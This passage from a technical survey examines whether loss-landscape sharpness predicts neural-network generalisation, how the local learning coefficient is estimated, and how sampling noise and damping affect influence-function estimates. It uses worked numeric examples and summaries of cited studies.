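| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Output for positive x | Largest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue after scaling by weight size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | x | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 0.5) | x | 4.25 | 2 |
| (10, 0.1) | x | 100.01 | 2 |

All three networks make the same predictions on every input, so they generalise equally well. Perturbation measures also differ between them. The worst weight change of length 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.01 at (1, 1) and by about 0.5 at (10, 0.1).

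The volume of the low-loss region can't distinguish the three networks either. The area between the curves w₁w₂ = 0.9 and w₁w₂ = 1.1 is infinite and contains all of them. Dinh and colleagues proved that the low-loss region around any minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer also has infinite volume, provided neither layer's weights are all zero. Such a minimum is infinitely flat by volume, but if its Hessian isn't zero, equivalent networks can have arbitrarily large top Hessian eigenvalues.

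Training doesn't choose the scale α arbitrarily. With infinitely small steps, gradient descent on the two-weight network keeps w₁² − w₂² constant. If this difference starts at c, the final sharpness is √(c² + 4). Balanced starting weights give 2, while c = 3 gives about 3.6 for the same final function, so sharpness depends partly on the starting weights. Andreyev and Beneventano saw a related effect in real networks, where rescaling the initial weights changed the level at which the largest eigenvalue settled. Dinh and colleagues' argument proves that a network can generalise well without being flat, but it doesn't settle whether flatness predicts generalisation among the networks that training produces.

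### Adaptive sharpness

A common remedy is adaptive sharpness, which scales each weight's perturbation by that weight's size. For small perturbations, this multiplies the Hessian entry in row i and column j by |wᵢ||wⱼ|. In the two-weight example, every entry becomes 1, so the largest eigenvalue is 2 for all three networks.

Scaling up a classifier's outputs still changes its adaptive sharpness. Suppose a classifier has one weight w and predicts the correct class with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). Its cross-entropy loss has curvature p(1 − p), so its adaptive sharpness is w²p(1 − p). Raising w from 3 to 6 lowers this from 0.41 to 0.09 without changing any classification. Some researchers therefore rescale the outputs to a standard size before measuring sharpness.

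### Does flatness predict generalisation?

The strongest large-scale evidence in favour comes from *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019). They trained 2,187 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, using three options for each of seven hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and the number of layers). They stopped training at about the same loss each time, then compared more than 40 measures with the generalisation gap, the difference between test error and training error. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

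They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of networks and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The best sharpness measure they highlight is based on how large a change the network can tolerate in each weight, relative to that weight's size. It scored 0.48, so it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly. The overall size of the weights scored 0.07.

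Jiang and colleagues also varied one hyperparameter at a time. As a baseline, they ranked the networks by the hyperparameter itself, using rules such as "a larger learning rate generalises better".

| Hyperparameter varied | Sharpness | Hyperparameter alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Batch size | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Dropout | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| Learning rate | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Depth | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Optimiser | 0.30 | −0.06 |
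| Weight decay | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Width | 0.27 | 0.17 |

Sharpness was seldom much better than the simple rule, and for dropout it was far worse. Much of its success could therefore come from reflecting how the network was trained. It still carried some predictive information after any two hyperparameters were accounted for. The amount was 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, similar to what remained for the true generalisation gap with random noise of standard deviation 0.05 added.

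Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to averaging over experimental settings. A measure that is always right in three settings and always wrong in a fourth is right 75% of the time, but it can't be a correct theory of generalisation. They compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments and judged each by its worst setting. Every measure got the direction wrong 100% of the time in at least one setting. Failing this strict test rules out a measure as a universal law, but it could still be useful for a narrower set of networks.

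In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested adaptive sharpness on larger, more modern networks. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training examples. Their main measure was the worst rise in loss on a set of 256 examples, averaged over sets. The set size is part of the definition, so values for different set sizes aren't comparable.

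| Networks | Correlation between sharpness and test error |
| --- | --- |
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | close to zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image model, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | no useful prediction on ImageNet, negative on sketches and other unusual images |
| 50 copies of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned with different random seeds | at most 0.04 |
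| ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of sharpness |
| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | as low as −0.68 |

Andriushchenko and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between sharpness and error among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, meaning that flatter networks tended to make fewer errors. The correlation did not hold when they compared all the ResNets together.

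The learning rate helps to explain these conflicting results. Higher learning rates went with lower sharpness both on CIFAR-10 and in the CLIP models, but they had opposite effects on test error. A high learning rate often helps a network that starts from random weights. Fine-tuning CLIP with a high learning rate can damage features it learned from a much larger dataset, which help with unusual images.

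Estimation noise could explain some of the weak correlations, but probably not the negative ones. Noise unrelated to test error shrinks a correlation towards zero without changing its sign. If the noise varies as much between networks as true sharpness does, an ordinary correlation of 0.6 shrinks to about 0.42. The BERT copies differ only in their random seeds, so their true sharpness may differ little and noise could hide a real relationship. Such noise can't produce the consistent negative correlations in the CLIP models.

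The evidence that sharper networks generalise better is weaker in VGG-16. Granziol and Baskerville show one pair of networks, trained with different optimisers, in which the sharper one had higher validation accuracy. But in their larger comparison, flatter networks were mostly more accurate. In five runs with an optimiser based on K-FAC, the largest eigenvalue rose from 6.7 to 711 while accuracy fell steadily from 65.0% to 56.0%. In the runs with Adam, there were two exceptions when they increased the damping at a fixed learning rate, with the sharper network ahead by 1.0 and 0.4 percentage points. Accuracy in similar experiments varied by 0.4 to 0.7 points between seeds, so both exceptions could be due to chance.

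More recent work hasn't restored confidence in sharpness as a general predictor. *Position* (2025) compares generalisation measures, including several based on flatness, across three architectures and two image datasets, and argues that many such measures are fragile.

### Why there may be no universal sharpness measure

The usual argument for flat minima assumes that the test loss is the training loss shifted slightly in parameter space. A shift of length d along an eigenvector with eigenvalue ν adds ½νd² to the loss, so the loss rises less at flatter minima. Chen and colleagues point out that this assumption need not hold. If the test loss differs from the training loss by an irregular bump, a flat minimum can have the larger generalisation gap.

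They argue that sharpness is more directly related to how strongly a network responds to small changes in its inputs. For squared loss at a perfect fit, they prove that low sharpness limits this response, although the limit also depends on the size of the weights and inputs. This is only an upper limit. In the two-weight network, the output is equally sensitive to the input at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although sharpness is about fifty times higher at the second point.

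Simple models also suggest that the right measure depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied a network that multiplies pairs of weights to form the coefficients of a linear prediction. With a suitable scaling, its average-case sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and its worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value. Average-case sharpness suits problems where only a few inputs matter, and worst-case sharpness suits those where many inputs matter about equally.

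Training methods that reduce sharpness often improve accuracy, but this doesn't prove that flatness is the cause. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found three outcomes in two-layer ReLU networks. In some settings, flatness provably implies good generalisation. In others, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly and the training methods fail. In a third group, such bad solutions exist but the methods still find good ones, so something besides flatness must explain their success.

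### Do two solutions share a basin?

Sharpness describes the loss around one point, so it can't establish whether two solutions belong to the same basin. In the ReLU example, one valley contains points with sharpness 2 and 100. Without the ReLU, the network outputs w₁w₂x, and both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) fit the training example with sharpness 2. Any path between them passes through a point where one weight is zero. The output there is zero and the loss is 0.5, so the two solutions lie in separate valleys even though their sharpness is equal.

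A more direct test measures the loss along a path between two solutions. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the path exceeds a linear interpolation between the endpoint losses. A low barrier on a straight path suggests that the two solutions share a basin. A high barrier is harder to interpret because a curved path may still connect them at low loss. For example, the straight line from (10, 0.1) to (0.1, 10) passes through (5.05, 5.05), where the loss is about 300, but the curve w₁w₂ = 1 connects the same endpoints at zero loss.

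In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) found that curved low-loss paths connect separately trained image classifiers, a property called mode connectivity. If nearly all good solutions are connected in this way, finding a curved path does little to identify which basin a network is in.

Straight paths distinguish solutions better, but one first has to remove differences that don't affect the function, such as the scale of each layer and the order of the hidden neurons. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, avoided much of this problem by training two copies of a network from a shared checkpoint with different batch orders. When they made the copies after a short period of training, the straight path between the final networks often had almost no barrier.

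Sampling noise is much easier to control in the loss barrier along a path than in an eigenvector. The difference in loss between two points on the path is an average over examples. If the per-example differences have a standard deviation of 1, then 10,000 examples give a standard error of 0.01, however many weights the network has. Using the same examples at every point cancels much of the noise. Choosing the highest point still biases the estimated barrier slightly upwards, but a fresh set of examples can correct this.

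### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient describes how quickly a low-loss region shrinks as the permitted loss decreases. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight space near a solution where the loss is within ε of its minimum. For small ε, V(ε) is proportional to ε^q, up to a possible logarithmic factor, and q is the local learning coefficient.

If k directions curve upwards and the loss is exactly constant in the others, the region's width in each curved direction is proportional to √ε. The volume is then proportional to ε^(k/2), so q = k/2 whatever the size of the positive eigenvalues. A flatter direction, such as one in which the loss rises as the fourth power of distance, adds only 1/4 to q instead of 1/2. In the ReLU example, q is 1/2 everywhere along the valley, although the sharpness varies without limit.

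The coefficient doesn't distinguish the separate valleys at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), because q is 1/2 in both. It describes the kind of basin a network is in, so it complements a path test.

Counting zero eigenvalues would be hopeless with a noisy Hessian. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate q by sampling weights near the solution w* instead. Their method draws weights w with probability proportional to

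exp(−M[L(w) + ½δ‖w − w*‖²]), where M = n/ln n.

The second term keeps the samples close to w*. The estimate of q is M times the difference between the average sampled loss and L(w*).

For a quadratic loss, the sampled distance along an eigenvector with eigenvalue ν has variance 1/(M(ν + δ)). The average rise in loss is half of ν times this variance, so the estimate is

q ≈ ½ Σᵢ νᵢ/(νᵢ + δ).

Eigenvalues far above δ contribute 1/2 each, and those far below it contribute almost nothing. The constant δ therefore acts as damping. With δ = 0.02, the formula gives 0.495 at (1, 1) and 0.500 at (10, 0.1), even though the sharpness differs fiftyfold.

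The choice of δ matters far more when a network has many small eigenvalues. The earlier example, with ten eigenvalues of 10 and ten million of 0.001, has a true coefficient of about 5 million. The formula gives about 240,000 for δ = 0.02 and about 4.2 million for δ = 0.0002. Comparisons between networks are meaningful only if they use the same δ.

### How sampler settings affect the estimate

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics draws the samples by adding random noise to ordinary training steps:

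1. Start at w*.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a random batch and add δ(w − w*).
3. Multiply the result by −½hM, where h is the step size, and add it to the weights.
4. Add independent Gaussian noise with variance h to every weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, discard the early samples and average the loss over the rest.

With full-batch gradients and a quadratic loss, a step size of h makes the sampled variance along an eigenvector too large by a factor of 1/(1 − ha/4), where a = M(ν + δ). The sampler diverges once h reaches 4/a, so the steepest direction limits the step size. Reaching 63% of the final variance takes about 1/(ha) steps, so the flattest directions determine how long the sampler must run.

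With 50,000 training examples, M is about 4,600. In the same example, a step size of 10⁻⁵ inflates the contribution of the steep directions by about 13%. With δ = 0.0002, the flat directions need about 18,000 steps to reach 63% of their final variance. After 1,000 steps they would have reached only about 5%, so the estimated coefficient would be roughly one-twentieth of its correct value. This error could easily be missed because the average can look steady over a short run.

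Batch noise pushes the estimate in the other direction. If the gradient along some direction varies between examples with variance C, batches of size B add hM²C/(4B) times as much variance per step as the deliberate noise does. With C = 1 and B = 100 in this example, the extra variance is about 53% of the deliberate noise's variance. The estimate can also become negative if w* isn't a minimum, because the sampler can then find weights with lower loss.

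Researchers can test samplers on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions such as ReLU between them, because the true coefficient is known for these networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) built such a benchmark in *From Global to Local*. The most accurate method they tested was a version of Langevin sampling that adapts each weight's step size to the size of its recent gradients. This plausibly helps because a single step size works poorly across both steep and flat directions. Hitchcock and Hoogland also warn that the standard convergence proofs rely on assumptions that probably fail when the loss has many flat directions.

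The benchmark covers linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, but accuracy on these doesn't guarantee accuracy on transformers, where the true coefficient is generally unknown. For transformers, researchers can only check whether the estimate, or at least the ranking of networks, stays the same when they change δ, the step size, the batch size and the length of the run.

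## What happens to the noise when an influence function inverts the Hessian?

The estimate of the local learning coefficient depends on how many eigenvalues exceed the damping δ. An influence score depends on small eigenvalues more directly, because it divides by them. An error too small to notice in a spectrum can therefore double a score or reverse its sign.

### The error of an inverse

Let H be the true curvature matrix and H + E its estimate. The inverses of the two matrices differ by exactly

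(H + E)⁻¹ − H⁻¹ = −(H + E)⁻¹ E H⁻¹.

The error of the inverse is (H + E)⁻¹ − H⁻¹ = −(H + E)⁻¹EH⁻¹. Multiplying both sides by H + E on the left and by H on the right confirms this, because each side becomes −E. If E is small, the (H + E)⁻¹ in the right-hand expression is close to H⁻¹, so the error is approximately −H⁻¹EH⁻¹.

By this formula, if E couples the eigenvectors vᵢ and vⱼ with strength e, the matching entry of the inverse changes by −e/(νᵢνⱼ). Suppose H is diagonal with entries 100 (the steep direction) and 0.01 (the flat direction). An error that couples the two directions keeps its size in the inverse, since 100 × 0.01 = 1. An error within the steep direction shrinks by a factor of 10,000, and one within the flat direction grows by the same factor.

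Suppose half of all batches overestimate the flat eigenvalue by 0.005 and the other half underestimate it by the same amount. Its inverse should be 100, but the batches give 67 or 200. These average 133, which is a third too high, as in the earlier example with batches of 0.5 and 1.5. The first-order formula predicts 50 and 150, so it gives roughly the right spread but misses the bias. The same error in the steep eigenvalue would change its inverse by only 0.0000005.

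The result is worse when a negative error is larger than the eigenvalue, because the inverse changes sign. An error of −0.012 changes the flat eigenvalue from 0.01 to −0.002 and its inverse from 100 to −500, so a helpful training example would look very harmful.

Damping prevents this. With δ = 0.1, the two kinds of batch give 8.7 and 9.5, so the random variation almost disappears. But damping also lowers the inverse of the true eigenvalue from 100 to 9.1. The noise is lower because the calculation now estimates a different quantity, in which the flat direction has one-eleventh of its original weight.

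If neither H nor H + E has negative eigenvalues, damping also gives a simple guarantee. Neither damped inverse can stretch a vector by more than 1/δ, so the exact identity limits the norm of the error to

‖E‖/δ².

In the example the limit is 0.005/0.01 = 0.5, and the largest actual change is 0.43. Nam and Ahn (2026), in *FOAM*, proved a more general version of this limit for Shampoo, an optimiser that uses roots of inverse matrices. The error in their case comes from reusing an out-of-date matrix instead of from sampling, but the algebra is the same. They also warn that too much damping hides curvature information that the optimiser needs.

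The guarantee fails for a batch Hessian with negative eigenvalues. In the spiked Wigner model, the lowest eigenvalue is near −2s, so δ must be at least 2s. For eigenvalues that should be zero, the correct damped inverse is 1/δ. The average is still twice that at δ = 2s, but only about 7% too high at δ = 4s.

### Too few examples inflate the inverse

Matrices built from gradients have no negative eigenvalues, but sampling still biases their inverses upwards. Suppose the gradients are Gaussian with mean zero and P entries, and a researcher averages ggᵀ over n of them. A standard result is that the inverse of this average is too large by a factor of

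n/(n − P − 1)

in expectation, provided n exceeds P + 1. With P = 50 and n = 100 the factor is about 2, and with n = 1,000 it is 1.05. It grows without limit as n falls towards P + 1. If n is smaller than P, the matrix has no inverse at all. Large networks usually have more weights than examples, so influence functions for them need damping or some other restriction on the inverse.

The inflation applies to gradients outside the sample. Examples in the sample receive lower scores because each adds curvature along its own gradient, and the inverse divides by that curvature. With P = 50 and n = 100, using an example to estimate the matrix roughly halves its score. If a researcher estimates the curvature from some of the candidate examples and then ranks all of them, those in the sample are at a disadvantage.

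### When errors change the ranking

For a given query, each training example's score is the dot product of its gradient with the same vector, u = H⁻¹g′, where g′ is the query's gradient. An error in u can change the ranking of the examples only if it changes the direction of u, because an error in length alone multiplies every score by the same number.

If H is again the diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 0.01, and the query's gradient is (10, 0.1), then u = (0.1, 10). The table shows the scores of three training examples.

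| Training gradient | Exact score | Flat eigenvalue estimated as 0.015 | Flat eigenvalue estimated as 0.005 | Damped, δ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: (100, 1) | 20 | 16.7 | 30 | 10.9 |
| B: (20, 1.5) | 17 | 12 | 32 | 3.4 |
| C: (20, 2) | 22 | 15.3 | 42 | 3.8 |

The correct order is C, A, B. One kind of batch gives A, C, B and the other gives C, B, A. With damping, both kinds give A, C, B, so two researchers using different batches would agree on an order that differs from the undamped one. Agreement between repeated runs is therefore not evidence that δ is small enough.

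The inflation factor n/(n − P − 1) is an error of scale because, on average, it multiplies the whole inverse. The inverse from any single sample also has random errors that change the direction of u. Scale errors don't change which ten examples rank as most influential for one query. They do matter for predicting how much the loss would change, and for adding scores over several queries, because the length of u can be wrong by a different factor for each query.

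### Choosing the damping from the noise

Statisticians often improve a noisy matrix by linear shrinkage, which replaces the estimate Ĥ with a weighted average of Ĥ and a multiple of the identity matrix I. Damping does the same thing up to a constant:

Ĥ + δI = (1 + δ)[(1 − α)Ĥ + αI], where α = δ/(1 + δ).

Granziol and Baskerville use this decomposition to interpret damping in optimisers as shrinkage combined with a lower learning rate. In an influence function, the factor 1 + δ divides every score equally, so only the shrinkage affects the ranking.

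Shrinkage theory can be used to calculate the damping δ. Let t be the average eigenvalue of H, V the expected sum of squared errors in the entries of Ĥ, and D the sum of squared differences between the true eigenvalues and t. When the errors average to zero, the weighted average of Ĥ and tI with the smallest expected squared error gives tI a weight of V/(V + D), which is equivalent to setting δ = tV/D. The damping should therefore be proportional to the noise variance, so doubling the number of examples should halve the damping.

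Granziol and Baskerville make a related argument about optimisers. Sampling noise creates a bulk of eigenvalues around zero, where damping has the most effect, yet practitioners typically treat the damping δ as a technical constant and set it very low. Granziol and Baskerville built a method that uses random matrix theory to adjust δ during training, and it was very insensitive to δ's starting value.

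However, the best damping for estimating a matrix can be far too small for estimating its inverse. In the two-eigenvalue example, V is 0.000025, D is about 5,000 and t is about 50, so the formula gives δ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. That leaves the flat entry of the inverse at 67 or 200. Minimising the error of the inverse itself leads to a much larger value:

| Damping δ | Inverse in the flat direction | Root-mean-square error (true value 100) |
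| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 67 or 200 | 75 |
| 0.004 | 53 or 111 | 34 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 or 9.5 | 91 |

The best damping value, about 0.004, is close to the noise level, 0.005. Less damping leaves too much noise in the estimate, and far more damping removes most of the quantity being estimated. Researchers can estimate the noise level by comparing separate batches, so it is a better starting point for choosing the damping than a default constant.

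Accuracy in flat directions matters more if those directions carry useful information. Granziol and Baskerville regard them as mostly noise, but their evidence concerns how well optimisers generalise. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, suggest that in language models steep directions represent general features such as sentence structure, while flat ones hold more specific content. They took ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each, then compared their gradients in the language model OPT-1.3B. Unrelated sentences generally looked less similar when the gradients were multiplied by the damped inverse Hessian than when they were compared directly, so each sentence's relation to its own paraphrase was clearer.

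That experiment supports giving steep directions less weight, but it doesn't show that the smallest eigenvalues need accurate inverses. Klochkov and Liu used δ = 5 and estimated the average eigenvalue at 9.3 × 10⁻⁶, which gives a trace of about 12,000. At most 2,400 of the 1.3 billion eigenvalues can therefore exceed δ, so their influence calculation was close to a plain gradient comparison with a few thousand steep directions given less weight.

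### LiSSA

Large models need a way to compute u = (H + δI)⁻¹g′ without storing H. K-FAC and EK-FAC replace H with a matrix that is easy to invert, at the cost of approximation error. The LiSSA algorithm keeps H and improves a guess for u step by step:

uₜ = uₜ₋₁ − η[(Hₜ + δI)uₜ₋₁ − g′],

where η is a step size and Hₜ is the curvature matrix of a fresh random batch. At the correct u the bracket averages to zero. As Klochkov and Liu explain, this is ordinary stochastic gradient descent on the quadratic function ½uᵀ(H + δI)u − uᵀg′.

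Many implementations leave out the η in front of g′. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, note that the result then converges to u/η. With η = 0.001, every score is a thousand times too large unless the software rescales it, but the ranking is still correct.

Stopping after T steps leaves a truncation error. Starting from zero, and ignoring batch noise, the fraction of the solution still missing along an eigenvector with eigenvalue ν is

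(1 − η(ν + δ))ᵀ, where the exponent T is the number of steps.

In the two-eigenvalue example, a step size of η = 0.01 without damping solves the steep direction in one step, but after 1,000 steps the flat entry has reached only 9.5 of its final value of 100. Damping of 0.1 gives nearly the same answer, because stopping after T steps acts like damping of about 1/(ηT). Stopping early also suppresses noise as damping does. If noise changed the flat eigenvalue to 0.015 or 0.005, the entry would be 9.3 or 9.8. A short run that seems stable may therefore be heavily damped even if the researcher set δ to zero.

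Batch noise can make LiSSA diverge even when its average estimate converges. Suppose the curvature along some direction is 100 for one example in a hundred and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1. With one example per batch, no damping and η = 0.5, a step usually leaves the error unchanged, but one time in a hundred it multiplies the error by −49. The average error halves at each step, while the average squared error grows 25-fold. A single run would almost certainly end far from the answer.

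Klochkov and Liu derived a minimum batch size that prevents this, about twice the trace of the GGN divided by its largest eigenvalue. They assumed that gradients within a batch are mostly uncorrelated. They estimated the trace and the largest eigenvalue for five models and set T = 2/(ηδ) with δ = 5.

| Model | Largest eigenvalue | Minimum batch | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 270 | 100 images | 150 |
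| ResNet-50 | 470 | 87 images | 200 |
| OPT-1.3B | 780 | 30 tokens | 500 |
| Llama-1 7B | 1,600 | 50 tokens | 1,000 |
| Mistral 7B | 5,600 | 200 tokens | 2,000 |

Klochkov and Liu list a batch size of 5 for ResNet-50, but their formula and measurements give about 87, the value used here. For the language models, one sequence of text usually contains enough tokens.

These step counts are low because the damping is high. The number of steps is inversely proportional to δ, so Mistral would need 200,000 steps with δ = 0.05. Even after the recommended number of steps, about 14% of the solution is still missing in directions with no curvature.

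More steps reduce the truncation error but not the sampling error, because every step uses a new random batch. In Klochkov and Liu's bound, the squared sampling error is inversely proportional to the batch size. They also tested how batch size affects how fast the scores converge on ResNet-18, by correlating the scores for 500 test images at different steps of a 1,000-step run. The correlation approached 1 faster with batches of 100 and 200 than with batches of 10. This held even when they averaged ten runs with batches of 10 to match the total data used with batches of 100, so averaging many noisy runs is a poor substitute for a large enough batch.

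### Random projection

Another way to avoid a huge inverse is to compress the gradients first. The software multiplies each gradient by a random matrix S with m rows and P columns, where m is much smaller than P. It then computes the score in the smaller space:

(Sg′)ᵀ(SHSᵀ + δI)⁻¹(Sg).

Researchers usually justify this with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which a random projection approximately preserves the distances between points in a finite set. Roughly 10,000 dimensions are enough to preserve the distances between a million gradients to within 10%. But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that a projection can preserve distances without preserving an inverse.

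Without damping, they proved that m must be at least the rank of H, the number of its nonzero eigenvalues. If m is smaller, S sends to zero some nonzero gradient g in the range of H, the space spanned by the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues. The projected score of g with itself is then zero, although the true score gᵀH⁻¹g is positive. If S sends no nonzero vector in the range of H to zero, the projected scores are exact whenever both gradients lie in that range. In a large network, the rank of a gradient-based matrix is typically close to the number of training examples, so a dataset of a million examples would need about a million dimensions.

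With damping, the required m follows the effective dimension

d = Σᵢ νᵢ/(νᵢ + δ),

the same sum as in the estimate of the local learning coefficient, without the factor of ½. (The effective dimension used earlier for the noise edge has a different formula.) For a relative accuracy of ε, m must be roughly d/ε². Directions with eigenvalues far below δ no longer need accurate treatment, because δ dominates the matrix there before and after projection.

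The earlier example with ten eigenvalues of 10 and ten million of 0.001 has a rank of about ten million, but its effective dimension is only about 99,000 for δ = 0.1 and 1,000 for δ = 10. Hu and colleagues also proved that, for Gaussian projections, some matrices need this many dimensions, so no proof could improve the general rule.

The guarantee is weaker than it may appear, because it measures the error relative to undamped scores:

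|error| ≤ ε √(gᵀH⁻¹g) √(g′ᵀH⁻¹g′).

In the flat direction of the two-eigenvalue example, the undamped score of a unit gradient with itself is 100 and the damped score is 9.1. An accuracy of ε = 0.1 permits an error of 10, which is larger than the damped score. In steep directions the two scores nearly agree, so the guarantee is much more useful.

If H is the average of ggᵀ over the training examples, every training gradient lies in the range of H, but a test gradient may have a component outside it. The exact score ignores that component. Projection mixes it into the score, an error that Hu and colleagues call leakage.

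A two-weight example shows how this happens. Let H have diagonal entries 1 and 0, with training gradient (1, 0) and test gradient (0, 1), so the exact score is zero. Let S project onto one dimension, with random signs a and b as its only row. The projected gradients are then a and b, and the projected score is ab/(1 + δ). This equals +1/(1 + δ) or −1/(1 + δ) with equal probability, so the random draw determines whether an irrelevant training example looks helpful or harmful.

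Leakage shrinks as 1/√m, but the guarantee again requires m to be larger than the rank, even with damping. The theory therefore doesn't show that setting m by the much smaller effective dimension is enough for unseen test examples.

Leakage caused less trouble in Hu and colleagues' experiments than this suggests. They used three small image classifiers with 5,000 training and 500 test examples, and repeated each calculation with five random projections. As the theory predicts, errors began to fall once m was about as large as the effective dimension. But accurate projection didn't guarantee useful influence scores. They measured usefulness by the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted outputs and the actual outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. A large δ minimised the projection error, but an intermediate δ typically gave the best LDS.

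Hu and colleagues therefore recommend first choosing the δ that maximises the LDS on a small validation set with a large m, then fixing δ and setting m to between 10 and 100 times the effective dimension. For a matrix of rank 5,000, m is then smaller than the rank only if the effective dimension is below 500 (at 10 times) or below 50 (at 100 times). Choosing δ this way also requires retraining models, which rules out the method for the largest networks.

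Their theory compares projected scores with damped scores, so it can't show how closely either matches retraining. Hu and colleagues cite evidence from work on ASTRA, a more accurate solver, that low-curvature directions, which damping makes safe to discard, may be important for predicting real retraining effects.

### Replacing the inverse with sampled weights

Bayesian influence functions avoid inverting the Hessian. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) sample many sets of weights near the trained ones and record the loss on each example. If the losses on a training example and a query tend to rise and fall together, the training example gets a high score.

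The method draws weights w with probability proportional to exp(−M[L(w) + ½δ‖w − w*‖²]), the distribution used earlier for the local learning coefficient, but here M is an adjustable setting. To see why a covariance measures influence, add extra weight β on the loss ℓ of one training example, so that the probability gains a factor exp(−βℓ). Differentiating the average of a model output m(w) with respect to β at β = 0 gives two terms. The factor itself contributes −average(mℓ), and the requirement that probabilities sum to one contributes +average(m) × average(ℓ). Their sum is

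−Cov(m, ℓ).

Removing an example has the opposite sign, so the covariance plays the role of the influence score.

The ordinary damped score is the leading term of this covariance. Near a minimum, the sampled weights are approximately Gaussian with covariance matrix (H + δI)⁻¹/M. If both losses are roughly linear over the sampled region, their covariance is

g′ᵀ(H + δI)⁻¹g / M.

The next term depends on the curvature of the two individual losses, which ordinary influence functions ignore. The method replaces the inversion but keeps the damping. Kreer and colleagues set M to 200 and Mδ to 10,000 in their image experiments, so δ = 50. In a linear approximation, only directions with eigenvalues of about 50 or more would lose much weight.

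Sampling also adds noise. With N independent draws, the estimated correlation between two unrelated losses has a standard error of about 1/√N, or 0.022 for 2,000 draws. Among a million unrelated training examples, the largest false correlation would be about 0.11, so real correlations below that could be impossible to distinguish from noise. The noise has the same form as in random projection, because each draw gives the dot product of every gradient with one random vector. More draws therefore reduce it just as more rows in S do.

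Successive draws from Langevin sampling are also correlated, so they provide less information than the same number of independent draws. The image experiments used 400 draws with a step size of 10⁻⁵. If the sampler followed the basic update with these settings, neighbouring draws would have a correlation of 0.95 in flat directions. In those directions, the 400 draws would estimate a covariance about as well as 20 independent draws. Longer runs would reduce this noise, but an inaccurate sampler can also have a systematic bias that more draws don't remove.

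Kreer and colleagues also divide each covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses, so that examples with highly variable losses don't dominate. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that this version is more stable than the raw covariance and easier to follow during training. The division can change how examples rank, however, so the two versions aren't interchangeable.

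Kreer and colleagues tested how well the method predicts retraining on CIFAR-10, using a network with about two million weights. They retrained it 100 times on random subsets and repeated the experiment with five seeds. The Bayesian method's LDS matched EK-FAC's within the margin of error, though it was slightly higher on smaller datasets and slightly lower on larger ones. Both methods did better than plain gradient similarity and TRAK, a method based on random projection. The LDS varied substantially between seeds, but the two methods agreed within each seed, so much of the variation probably came from something they shared, such as the retrained models.

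The Bayesian scores did worse on a language model, a fine-tuned version of Pythia-14M, where they reached an LDS of 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for gradient similarity. The 0.110 was the best result from a wide search over sampler settings, so a researcher without retrained models to tune against would probably do worse. On images, results changed little between settings as long as the sampler converged. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to poor sampling and expect better samplers to close it.

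EK-FAC has estimation noise too. On Pythia-2.8B, Kreer and colleagues sometimes got different results when they repeated the EK-FAC calculation with the same settings, probably because EK-FAC estimates curvature from randomly sampled model outputs. On the largest models they tested, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC for 400 training sequences and 18 queries. They didn't run retraining experiments on models that large, where speed matters most, so the Bayesian method's accuracy at that size is unknown.

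## Has the finding that influence functions are fragile been replicated?

An influence score should predict the effect of removing a training example and retraining the model. Experiments since 2020 have consistently found that retraining results often don't match the scores for deep networks, but the proposed explanations differ. The claim that wider and deeper networks cause the problem has mostly not held up. Two better-supported explanations are that retraining measures something different from the score, and that common approximations distort the curvature.

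### The original experiments

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence scores with leave-one-out retraining, which deletes one training example, trains again and records the change in loss on a test example. To save computation, they retrained briefly from the already trained weights instead of from scratch. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

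They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, because a network for it is small enough that they could compute and invert the exact Hessian. A network with one hidden layer of five neurons reached a correlation of 0.97 when trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the hidden layer grew from 8 to 50 neurons, and it was considerably lower in a network with eight layers. Using an iterative solver instead of the exact inverse lowered the correlation only slightly, so solver error wasn't the main problem on Iris.

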